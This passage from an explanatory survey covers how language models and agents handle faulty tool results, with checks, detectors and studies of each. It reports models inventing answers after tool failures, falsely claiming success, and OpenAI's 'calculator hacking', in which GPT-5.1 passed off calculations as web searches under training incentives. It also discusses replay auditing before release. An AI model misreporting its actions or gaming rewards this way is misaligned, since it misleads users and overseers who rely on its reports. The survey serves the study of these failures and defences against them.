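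Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) at Amazon describe the system in more detail in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. On their benchmarks, its soundness was above 99%, meaning it almost never approved a statement that didn't follow from the rules. False approvals are the most worrying errors, but soundness doesn't count correct answers that the system failed to confirm, so a checker could score well while rejecting most correct answers. If even 1% of approvals were wrong, a company that sent out 10,000 approved answers a day would send out 100 wrong ones.

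To reach this accuracy, the system translates each text several times and compares the meanings of the results. If one translation has "> 12" and another has "≥ 12", the software can find the case where they differ, an employee with exactly 12 months of service. This helps catch occasional slips, but if every translation contains the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

Other research suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a manual review found that a model had correctly translated 90 of 108 steps of reasoning about programs (83.3%). A bad translation in that system could waste time but couldn't make the final result unsound, whereas in Amazon's service the translation helps determine the verdict.

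*NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports much higher accuracy, 96.4% and 100% on two sets of sentences about the order of events. Before testing, however, its developers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. That was reasonable, since an ambiguous sentence has no single correct translation, but a chatbot's users will still write such sentences. When the developers worked with real driving laws, the main difficulty was that the formal vocabulary lacked terms for things the laws mention.

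Amazon's service has the same limitation, because a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. Its guide gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may approve the statement.

Experts could study the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a year, and the statement didn't change as the proof grew longer. Amazon's customers can review their rules in a similar way, using a report that links each rule to the source document. They can't review each new question this way, because a model translates it while the employee waits. In the leave example, ordinary code could take the months of service from the personnel database, so the model couldn't misread "a year". The developer would also have to write code to withhold bad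 answers, because the service reports problems but doesn't block them.

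## What models do when a tool returns a wrong result

A program that multiplies two integers almost never gets the answer wrong, but other tools are less reliable. A database can return only half of its rows, and a web service can ignore part of a search. Even arithmetic can go wrong without an error message, as when JavaScript rounded the 18-digit product in *LLM Mental Math*. Ordinary software would pass such a result on, but a language model can reason about what it reads and might notice the error.

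### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, tested how models respond to a calculator that gives wrong answers. They say a tool's output is correct only if the input is right, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself works. A model that sends 6547 instead of 6574 has given the tool the wrong input. A robot's planner that hasn't looked inside a closed cupboard may lack the context to find a cup. Sun and colleagues kept the input and context right and made only the tool fail.

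The researchers generated 300 problems with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed each model the problems with the calculator's results already filled in. For (2 + 3) × 5, which equals 25, the broken calculator might change a digit and return 21, shift the magnitude and return 205, or flip the sign and return −25.

| Model | Alone, best prompt | Broken calculator | Broken calculator, step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with a warning |
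|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 22.7% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 76.0% | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 16.0% | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 56.7% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 83.7% | 93% | 95% |

Sun and colleagues write that the largest fall from a model's best score without a tool to its score with the broken calculator was Command-R's, at 47 points, but their full results show a fall of 62.6 points for GPT-3.5. Part of the fall comes from the prompts, because most of the best scores without a tool relied on worked examples, which the broken-calculator prompt lacked. With step-by-step prompts in both cases, GPT-3.5 scored 79.7% without a tool and 46% with the broken calculator, a fall of about 34 points.

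The model was warned that "the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked to verify the output. The text reports gains of up to 30 points, but GPT-3.5 gained 35 with step-by-step prompts. That brought it to 81%, about what it scored without a calculator. The warning led the model to do the sum itself, which wouldn't help with a calculation it can't do.

Sun and colleagues also had the models accept or reject 600 results, half of them wrong. Without a warning, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly and Command-R 62%; guessing would get 50%. Rejections depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the error. They became much rarer when the right answer was above a million, the range where people most need a calculator.

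### Newer models

All five models are now out of date, but newer ones make the same mistake. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a code executor and 300 arithmetic problems. Their software ran each program correctly, then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and flipped the sign in half the problems. A correct result of 60,033,768 might come back as 66,037,145.

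Without a tool, the models solved 85.3% of the problems on average. With the corrupted tool, they gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time, and nearly as often (33.5%) on problems they could solve alone. This rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Even when the tool's result was off by a factor of between 2 and 101, the models gave it as their answer 24.5% of the time on average.

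A further test suggests that the models adopted these numbers because they came from a tool. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong values when a tool call returned them, but only 1.8% when the same output appeared in the user's message. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap.

Some models worked out the right answer and still reported the wrong one. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen3 models in the runs where the models had adopted a wrong value from the code executor. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in about 90% of these runs and contained the correct value in about two thirds. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false result from the executor or a web search included a warning to the user.

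A tool that returns wrong results can leave a model worse off than having no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 school word problems. The model solved 83% with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful, and 14% when its results were off by about 10%. More capable models don't necessarily follow their tools less often. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with a neural network that classified items in a network of linked data. Among the models able to use this tool, agreement with it rose from 60% to 98% as capability increased, although at the top of that range a simpler tool was more accurate on some of the items.

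### Failures with and without an error message

In real work, an agent has to notice a bad result while working on something else. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this with six models in 1,920 trials. The trials used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. The models came in pairs, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, and an ordinary model.

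In most trials, Kraishan's software caused one fault partway through the task, after which the tools worked normally. Three of the four fault types produced an error message, for a timeout, a missing tool, or a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call. The fourth, silent corruption, left the format intact but changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list, or replaced a field. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent hadn't called the affected tool.

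| What happened | Agent treated the result as a problem | Task ended in the same state as a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how often they detected the error, because they also flagged 26.8% of correct results. If they flagged corrupted results without good reason at that same rate, they detected only about 44% of the corruptions.

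The last column compares only the final state of the simulated environment, which makes silent corruption look harmless. The corruption changed what the agent read but not the underlying data, so an agent that told its user the wrong account balance could still leave the environment in the right state. The figure for normal runs is only 63.3% because two runs of the same model on the same task often end differently.

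Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance, and made sure the tool never supplied them. When the tool's reply had the status "error", the model never made up an answer or a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]", the model made up one or the other 45.3% of the time.

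### How far to trust the 58.8%

Kraishan used a language model to judge whether an agent had noticed a problem. He gave the model one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether there had been a fault. Kraishan's paper reports that one author also labelled 100 trials by hand. The author and the model agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had labelled, for a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the model's mistakes were equally common with and without error messages, they would make the gap between those two conditions look smaller than it is, so the gap is probably real.

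The exact figure is much less certain, because with only 24 tasks the 95% confidence interval for silent corruption runs from 45.7% to 71.2%. The models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were also small or old by the standards of October 2026, and frontier models might do better.

I would be most careful with the result on reasoning models.

They treated results as problems 9.3 points less often than their siblings did, changed their next action 10.4 points more often after a fault, and ended in the right state about equally often. But reasoning first helped in two other experiments. Yang and colleagues found that both Qwen3 models adopted fewer wrong results from the code executor when they reasoned first, and the smaller model's rate fell from 52.2% to 39.4%. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, stopped four agents from reasoning before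 they acted, and confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs with a fault.

The results may differ because the experiments measured different things. Kraishan's judge could count only what an agent wrote after the tool returned its result, while the other two experiments graded final answers. A reasoning model may express doubt in its reasoning but not in its message, as the Qwen3 models often did in Yang and colleagues' runs, and would then appear to detect fewer errors than it does.

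### Why warnings work in some tests and not in others

In 480 of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan told two Claude models in the prompt to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. This instruction made no difference; with silent corruption, detection went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues' one-line warning, by contrast, had raised some scores by 30 points or more.

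Kraishan suggests that a general instruction becomes less effective when a model is in the middle of a task. That may be part of the explanation, but warnings can work in long tasks too. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks of five or more steps in which a tool sometimes returned a well-formed but senseless value, such as a negative number of items in stock. When the bad value appeared only once, a prompt that mentioned possible failures raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%, while MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%.

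A better explanation is that a warning helps when the model has some way to recognise the error. Sun and colleagues' models could do the sum themselves, and a stock count of −3 is obviously impossible. But an agent that reads a share price 30% too high may have nothing to compare it with. Kaynar and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their instruction never to invent a value reduced confident wrong answers from 15% to 6% when the system denied access to a file, but the rate went from 38% to 40% when a tool returned only part of the data.

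The wording also differed. Sun and colleagues told the model that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan asked only for a check. This difference probably matters less, since Zhang and colleagues warned their agents about unreliable results and saw only modest gains.

### Withholding a result instead of flagging it

Ordinary code can look for evidence that the model doesn't have. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had agents count the records in a 400-record catalogue that met certain conditions, such as tumour samples that had passed a quality test. The catalogue service sometimes ignored a filter or made some other mistake without reporting an error. It returned only the count, so the agent couldn't inspect the records.

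After each query, code outside the model sent further queries to test whether

N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour),

where N is the count that the service returns. Suppose there are 250 tumour samples, of which 180 passed. A working service returns 180, 70 and 250, and the equation holds. If the service ignores the quality filter, it returns 250 all three times, and 250 + 250 isn't 250. The code can tell that something is wrong without knowing the right count.

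Dip and colleagues then compared what happened to wrong counts under different arrangements, averaged over seven open models:

| Arrangement | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| A second model judges the result and advises the agent | 71.7% |
| Code checks the count and warns the agent | 70.1% |
| The same warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Code checks the count and withholds it if the check fails | 1.7% |

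The second model helped little because it had no more evidence than the first. The warning was based on sound evidence but also helped little, and most models still reported the number. Newer models responded unevenly to the same kind of warning. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%. Withholding the count kept wrong answers to at most 1.4% for each of the three GPT-5.6 models tested.

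Withholding mostly replaces a wrong answer with no answer. It also reduced the open models' correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4% when the service was faulty, but left their accuracy at 84.9% when it worked. Dip and colleagues also tried having code repair failed counts by recomputing them another way. On faults it wasn't designed for, this produced 49 wrong counts marked as verified, which are worse than unmarked wrong counts because users have more reason to believe them.

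These faults were artificial, but similar ones are common. Dip and colleagues sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research services, and 11 failed silently in at least one way. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Comparing each request with the service's published list of parameters and rejecting any unknown name is enough to catch faults like this. On nine of the services, that check alone reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%.

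### Choosing checks that catch the error

A check can only find errors that violate the property it tests. If the catalogue service counted every sample whose type begins with "tumour", including "tumour-adjacent", all three counts would be too high in the same way, so the equation would still hold. On six new kinds of fault, Dip and colleagues' check only reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%.

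The check also needs information that doesn't come from the faulty result. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Their monitoring system, which recomputed such totals in code and ran other checks, reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data were incomplete. Recomputing the total from the same half of the rows gives $32,000 again. A separate query for the number of rows would have shown that some were missing.

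For 6,574 × 9,132, two quick checks catch most of the errors that Sun and colleagues introduced. The product must lie between 54 million (6,000 × 9,000) and 70 million (7,000 × 10,000), and it must leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 9, a test known as casting out nines.

| Result | Between 54 and 70 million? | Leaves 6? |
|---|---|---|
| 60,033,768 (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| 60,053,768 (changed digit) | Yes | No |
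| 600,033,768 (extra zero) | No | Yes |
| −60,033,768 (flipped sign) | No | No |
| 69,033,768 (0 changed to 9) | Yes | Yes |

The last error passes both checks, but a second implementation of multiplication would catch it because the calculator itself is at fault. A second calculator was little use when the errors came from the hand-over. The two programs should share as little code as possible, since the false proof of the Collatz conjecture got past two Lean checkers that had different bugs. Running the same program twice is not enough. In Dip and colleagues' tests, sending every call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong because the fault persisted. With tools that take actions, it also repeated bookings, payments and messages. None of these checks would catch a wrong argument sent to a sound tool.

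Units need a separate check. Suppose the hospital's database returns a patient's weight as 154, in pounds, and the dosing tool reads it as kilograms. The limit of 300 kg wouldn't catch the error, because 154 kg is a plausible weight. At 2 mg per kilogram, the patient would get 308 mg instead of 140 mg. If the database returns the unit with the number, ordinary code can convert the weight or stop the calculation.

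*ToolGate* (2026) checks the result of every tool call and accepts it only if it satisfies a written postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the tool's output. In the paper's example, a tool lists the files in a folder, and the postcondition requires the list to match the system's own record of that folder. This check amounts to a second implementation of the tool, and it works only while the record is up to date.

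A safety case can't rely on the model to catch wrong tool results. Suppose the accounting agent's tools return a wrong value in 5 of every 1,000 calls. At the rates Kraishan measured, the model would flag about 3 of those 5, along with about 267 of the 995 correct results. Even if someone found and corrected the 3 errors among the roughly 270 flagged results, the 2 missed errors would leave a 0.2% error rate per call, most of the 0.25% the agent is allowed.

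The hospital would therefore have to list the ways each tool can fail, show which check catches each failure, and have ordinary code withhold any result that fails a check. It would also need a plan for what the nurse does next, because the patient would go without a dose until someone calculates it another way.

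## A factory data assistant that invented its search terms

A tool can work correctly and still return misleading results when a model queries it for something that doesn't exist. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), by Chethan, an engineer at Siemens, describes a case from the development of a factory data assistant. The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and had twelve analytics tools. The data were correct, and so were the query templates that the tools filled in with the model's arguments. The factory was simulated, so Chethan could look up the right answers.

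A user asked for defect trends at the bonding station, where the factory glues parts together. The model passed `BOND-1` as the station name. The database listed the station as `S4`, the fourth of six on the line, and had no entry for `BOND-1`. The query returned no rows, and the assistant reported that bonding quality was excellent, although the bonding station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

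| Step | What happened | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model called a tool instead of answering from memory | Yes |
| Selection | It chose a tool that searches defect records | Yes |
| Arguments | It passed `BOND-1` instead of `S4` | No |
| Execution | The database looked for `BOND-1` and found nothing | Yes |
| Return | The empty result went back to the model | Yes |
| Report | The model took "no rows" to mean "no defects" | No |

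A more careful report could have made up for the bad argument. If the assistant had written that it found no records for a station called `BOND-1`, anyone who worked on the line would have spotted the problem.

In Chethan's account, the assistant's answer apparently also discussed overheated adhesive and included a chart of failure types, although the tool had returned nothing to put in a chart. Either the model invented those as well, or the account combines more than one run.

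### Seventy-two questions

To measure how often this happens, Chethan simulated six businesses, from an aircraft factory to a warehouse, and wrote 12 questions for each, one per tool. The questions used everyday names such as "the bonding station". When the tools accepted any text, 31 of the 72 calls (43%) contained an identifier the model had made up, such as `CNC-BAY-A` or `TABLET-PRESS-1`. The rate was between 33% and 50% in every business.

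The outcome of the remaining calls is less clear because Chethan's text and results table disagree. According to the text, 27 of the 31 made-up identifiers led to empty results and 4 to database errors. The table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31, and the figures add up to 72 only if the two groups are separate. Either way, the model retrieved the right data in at most 14 cases.

The 43% is weaker evidence about the model than it might seem, because a free-text field gives no indication that the bonding station is called `S4`. A new employee would also have had to guess or ask someone.

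Real services also leave callers to guess which search terms they accept. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, queried live commercial services and found one where a search for people with the rank `vp` returned 28,417 results, while `vice_president` returned none and no error message. They then gave 12 models ordinary tasks with such services. When a tool's description gave only examples of the accepted terms, the models used a wrong term in all 88 attempts. When a description listed every term in prose, they used a correct one 88% to 91% of the time. After a bad search, the models detected the failure in 12% of cases, never repaired it, and in 41% wrongly reported to the user that something didn't exist.

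### A list of permitted values

Chethan's remedy is to let each tool accept only values from a defined vocabulary:

1. A configuration file lists the factory's stations, products and defect codes, and the links between them.
2. Software copies the permitted values into the tool descriptions, so the model can read that a station must be one of `S1` to `S6` and what each one does.
3. Ordinary code checks every call before the database runs it. It rejects `BOND-1` with a message that lists the valid options.
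4. The model tries again with `S4`.

The explanations in the tool description matter because the error message in Chethan's example contains only the six codes. A model with only those codes would have to pick one at random.

With this design, none of the 72 calls contained a made-up identifier, and all 72 retrieved the right data. The first result would hold for any model, because the code rejects unknown values. The second is more informative, because the check can't make the model pick the right station from the list. Even so, 72 successes are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4% at the 95% confidence level.

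The test also doesn't separate the effect of telling the model the permitted values from the effect of enforcing them. Li and colleagues' results suggest that telling it accounts for most of the improvement. When they moved a vocabulary from examples in the description to a complete list in the schema, the formal definition of the tool's arguments, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Listing the values in prose had already brought the models to about 90% success, although for different vocabularies.

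In *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), Chethan explains that the same file also generates the simulated factory, so the list and the database always match. In a real factory, engineers would have to compile the list from years of inconsistent names and then keep it up to date, which Chethan concedes may be harder than building the assistant.

### When an empty result means "none"

The vocabulary also makes empty results easier to interpret. If code has confirmed that `S4` exists, an empty result means nobody recorded a defect there in the period searched, though one may still have occurred. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes labelling each piece of evidence as found, empty, failed or out of date, and never turning a missing value into a zero. Whether an empty match counts as "none" then depends on how complete the source is.

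Another approach is to make the model declare whether it got an answer. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, when an empty result arrived marked "ok", Gemini 2.5 Flash made up an answer or an excuse in 4.7% to 8.1% of cases, depending on the prompt. The researchers then told it to begin each reply with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. Across all the kinds of tool failure they tested, false reports fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But their instruction treats every empty result as a failure. That is right for a bank balance, which always exists, but a search for problems at a factory station may come back empty because there were none that week.

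### A valid name for the wrong machine

If the model had passed `S3`, Chethan's check would have accepted it. In the aircraft factory, `S3` is the riveting station, so the user would have received a chart of real defects from the wrong machine. The specification requires only that the station exist, and code can't tell from the list of stations which one the user meant.

Some systems use constrained decoding to stop the model from writing an invalid value, instead of rejecting the value afterwards. Software removes every next token that would break the required format. Suppose a model gives `BOND-1` a probability of 90%, `S3` 5% and `S4` 4%. Once the software rules out `BOND-1`, the most likely choice is `S3`, which produces a valid call to the wrong station. A rejection message would have given the model a chance to reconsider. A model that has read what the codes mean should do better than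 the one in this example, but the constraint itself doesn't help it choose.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested the method on five models with up to 4 billion parameters. It raised the share of outputs in the required format to 100% for every model, from as low as 78.6%. It also corrected prices that a model had written as text instead of numbers. But on a task that required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint. Another model requested both but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email.

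Enforcing formats is still worthwhile. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a user wanted to turn off automatic email replies. The agent picked the right account and the right tool but passed the word "False" as text instead of the logical value false. The system treated any non-empty text as true, so the replies stayed on while the agent reported success. Checking the argument's type would have caught this error.

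Ambiguous requests are harder. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" at a company with several people of that name. The models never chose the wrong tool, but when they had to act on each request directly, they acted on the wrong person, document or meeting in 24% to 26% of runs.

The researchers then added a gate that compares the possible targets. If s<sub>1</sub> is the score of the best match and s<sub>2</sub> that of the runner-up, the agent may act only if

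s<sub>1</sub> > τ and s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub> > δ,

where τ is a minimum score and δ a minimum lead. Otherwise it has to ask the user. In the experiment, prompts told the models to make this comparison, so the scores were not calibrated probabilities. The gate eliminated actions on the wrong target, but completed tasks fell from 74% to 31.7%. It therefore prevented about 26 wrong actions in every 100 runs and held up about 42 right ones. That may be a fair price before deleting a file, but it would soon annoy someone who only wants to see a chart.

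For read-only questions, a simpler safeguard is to show the user what the tool looked up. Chethan's design attaches the station's details to every result, so ordinary code could print "Riveting station (S3)" above the chart. A user who had asked about bonding could then see the mistake at once.

### Food orders with no visible fault

How often does a model produce a well-formed request that is wrong? A study from November 2026 gives a clean measurement for one narrow task. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to turn typed pizza orders into structured ones, and ran it on 1,357 orders written by people:

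| Outcome | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1,197 | 88.2% |
| Unreadable, or refused by the model | 111 | 8.2% |
| Well formed but wrong | 49 | 3.6% |

Software can catch the 111 and ask the customer again, but the 49 go straight to the kitchen. In one of these, the customer's coke was missing, and in another, two pizzas had become one pizza with "small" as a topping. Every item was on the menu, so a defined vocabulary alone would not have helped. The orders cover a small domain, like the template questions AI21 used to train Jurassic-X, and the model had trained on thousands of examples from that domain.

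The output format affects how many errors stay hidden. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues trained the same model to write orders in six formats, with five training runs for each. These are three of them:

| Format | Exactly right | Unreadable | Well formed but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 87.5% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| The dataset's own notation | 85.8% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
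| JSON, a common format for tool calls | 81.6% | 0.3% | 14.9% |

JSON orders were almost always readable, so a developer who counted only visible failures would have chosen the format that most often led to the wrong pizza. Much of the advantage of plain words came from requests such as "no onions", which the model could write as the customer had said them. The model got such a negation wrong without a visible failure in 2.0% of orders when it used the dataset's notation, compared with 0.2% when it used plain words.

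The researchers tested only small models on pizza orders, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that the factory assistant could work better if the model chose "bonding station" from a list of plain names and ordinary code translated it into `S4`.

### Looking for bad calls inside the model

A model's hidden states may reveal an error in a tool call that looks well formed. In January 2026, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small neural network to recognise bad calls from these states. The network reads the model's last layer at the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket, and estimates the probability that the call is wrong. Software can then block the call before the tool runs. To train the network, the researchers had each model write calls for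 questions with known answers and labelled every mismatch as an error.

Accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 86.4% across three models, but these figures flatter the method:

| Model | Accuracy of the detector | Accuracy of approving every call | Bad calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 83% | 62% |

Most calls are good, so a detector that approves every call scores well. For Qwen 7B, it would have scored higher than the trained detector. The trained detector missed between 38% and 47% of the bad calls, depending on the model. Asking GPT-OSS-20B the same question three times and comparing the calls worked better. This caught 79% of the bad calls with no false alarms, but took several times as much computation.

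*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, August 2026) is a follow-up covering 18 models, including some with 70 billion parameters. It found that detectors worked better on larger models, and usually better on the middle and later layers than on the last layer, which Healy and colleagues had used. The detectors could also catch arguments with the right type but the wrong value, which a schema can't. But when set to catch 90% of bad calls, they also flagged about 34% of good calls from the 70-billion-parameter models, and 50% to 60% from models with about 8 billion.

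Suppose an agent passes wrong arguments in 20 of every 1,000 calls, the rate assumed for the accounting agent. A detector that catches 90% of the wrong calls would flag 18 of them and about 333 of the 980 good calls, so someone would have to review about 350 calls to correct 18.

A detector might also do worse with a factory's own tools. Yeats and colleagues trained one to spot wrong values in one collection of tool calls and tested it on another. It ranked a bad call above a good one at most about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. And a developer who can reach a model only through a company's servers usually can't read its hidden states.

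## How GPT-5.1 used a web tool as a calculator and said it had searched

A log can also show that a model's account of its own work is false. The reasoning version of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool to do a calculation, then presented this to the user as a web search. OpenAI's post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (16 June 2026) calls this "calculator hacking". It was the most frequent misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in any of the models the post covers.

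Suppose a user asks what $6,574 is worth in yen today. The model recalls a rate of 150 yen to the dollar from its training data and has the browser tool multiply. In simplified form, the log might contain this:

```json
{
  "tool": "browser",
  "action": "calculate",
  "input": "6574 * 150",
  "result": "986100"
}
```

If the reply then gives 986,100 yen "according to current rates", the multiplication is exact but the model hasn't looked up the rate. If the true rate were 160, the answer would be 65,740 yen too low. The user has no reason to doubt it, because the reply describes a search.

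### How OpenAI replays old conversations

OpenAI studied the behaviour by replaying real conversations with a different model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Sampling. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
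2. Regeneration. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Audit. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Counting. A language model labels each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with a given label becomes the forecast.
5. Comparison. After the release, they label real conversations in the same way and check the forecast.

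The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and identifying details were removed.

Unlike a set of test questions, replay doesn't require anyone to think of the misbehaviour first, and few people would have written a test for a model that uses its web tool as a calculator and says it searched. Replay also samples far more replies, so it can detect rarer behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, 300 typical questions have only about a 10% chance of showing it at least once, while 100,000 replayed conversations should show it about 35 times. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

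Models also seem less likely to recognise a replay as a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.1% of the replayed ones, 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of the conventional tests.

Williams and colleagues ran their replay audit on GPT-5.1 after its release, when they already knew about the calculator hacking. They conclude that the audit would have found the hacking before release, but they call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

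Replaying a conversation is harder when the model used tools. Software can repeat a calculation exactly, but not a web search, and an agent that edits files or sends messages could do real damage during the test. For coding agents, OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, the simulated runs became hard to distinguish from real ones. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

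### Why training might reward an empty call

OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Rewarding any use of the web tool would be enough to produce the empty calls.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and any use of the browser adds 0.2, because the developers want answers based on sources. These numbers are invented. The model makes eight attempts at a sum it can do alone. All eight are correct, and two of them include a needless calculation in the browser. The average reward is

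(2 × 1.2 + 6 × 1.0) / 8 = 1.05.

Many training methods make attempts that score above the average more likely and attempts that score below it less likely. The two attempts with the browser call are 0.15 above the average and the other six are 0.05 below, so training makes the call more likely even though it changed no answer. A real search would get the same bonus, but it takes more tokens and can return misleading pages, like the ones about Coventry City.

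Lin and Xu's bonus for running code earlier likewise led to more runs without better answers. The extra runs may have been sensible checks, but the model would have earned the bonus for pointless runs too.

A bonus for tool calls explains why a model would make them, but not why it would describe them as searches. The description probably comes from a second incentive, such as a grader that gives higher scores to answers that look researched. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, calls what seems to be the same behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that the model may also be avoiding citations, because an answer based on a search should cite the pages it used, and a calculation has no pages to cite.

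Developers could give the bonus only for real searches, which they can tell apart from calculations in the log. The model might then learn to run a needless search and ignore the results. Penalising tool calls, as Zeng and colleagues did to cut unnecessary use, would remove the incentive to make such calls, but it wouldn't make the model describe its remaining calls accurately.

### How often later models misreport their tools

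OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported that 7.7% of GPT-5.1's replies in ordinary use were deceptive, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.2. It counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which includes false claims about which tools ran or what they returned. The older GPT-5 was only slightly worse than GPT-5.2. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 and had become rare by GPT-5.2, so it probably caused much of GPT-5.1's higher rate.

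It didn't stay rare. These are some of the rates that Williams and colleagues give per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, forecast from replay | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

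GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in about one in 480 replies. That total includes replies that didn't need a tool, so the rate among replies that involve tools is probably higher.

Before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI judged that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. The two behaviours that specifically involve tools then roughly tripled. Both remained uncommon, so the judgement may have been fair for ChatGPT as a whole, but a company whose product depends on tool calls would want to know about the increase.

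The forecasts in the table come from an improved replay that the researchers ran in April, after the release but before they looked at the results. It predicted the rise in false tool results almost exactly, but its forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall when it rose. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay and the real product. They suspect the main problem was that the replay ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. They estimate that if the replay had matched the product perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

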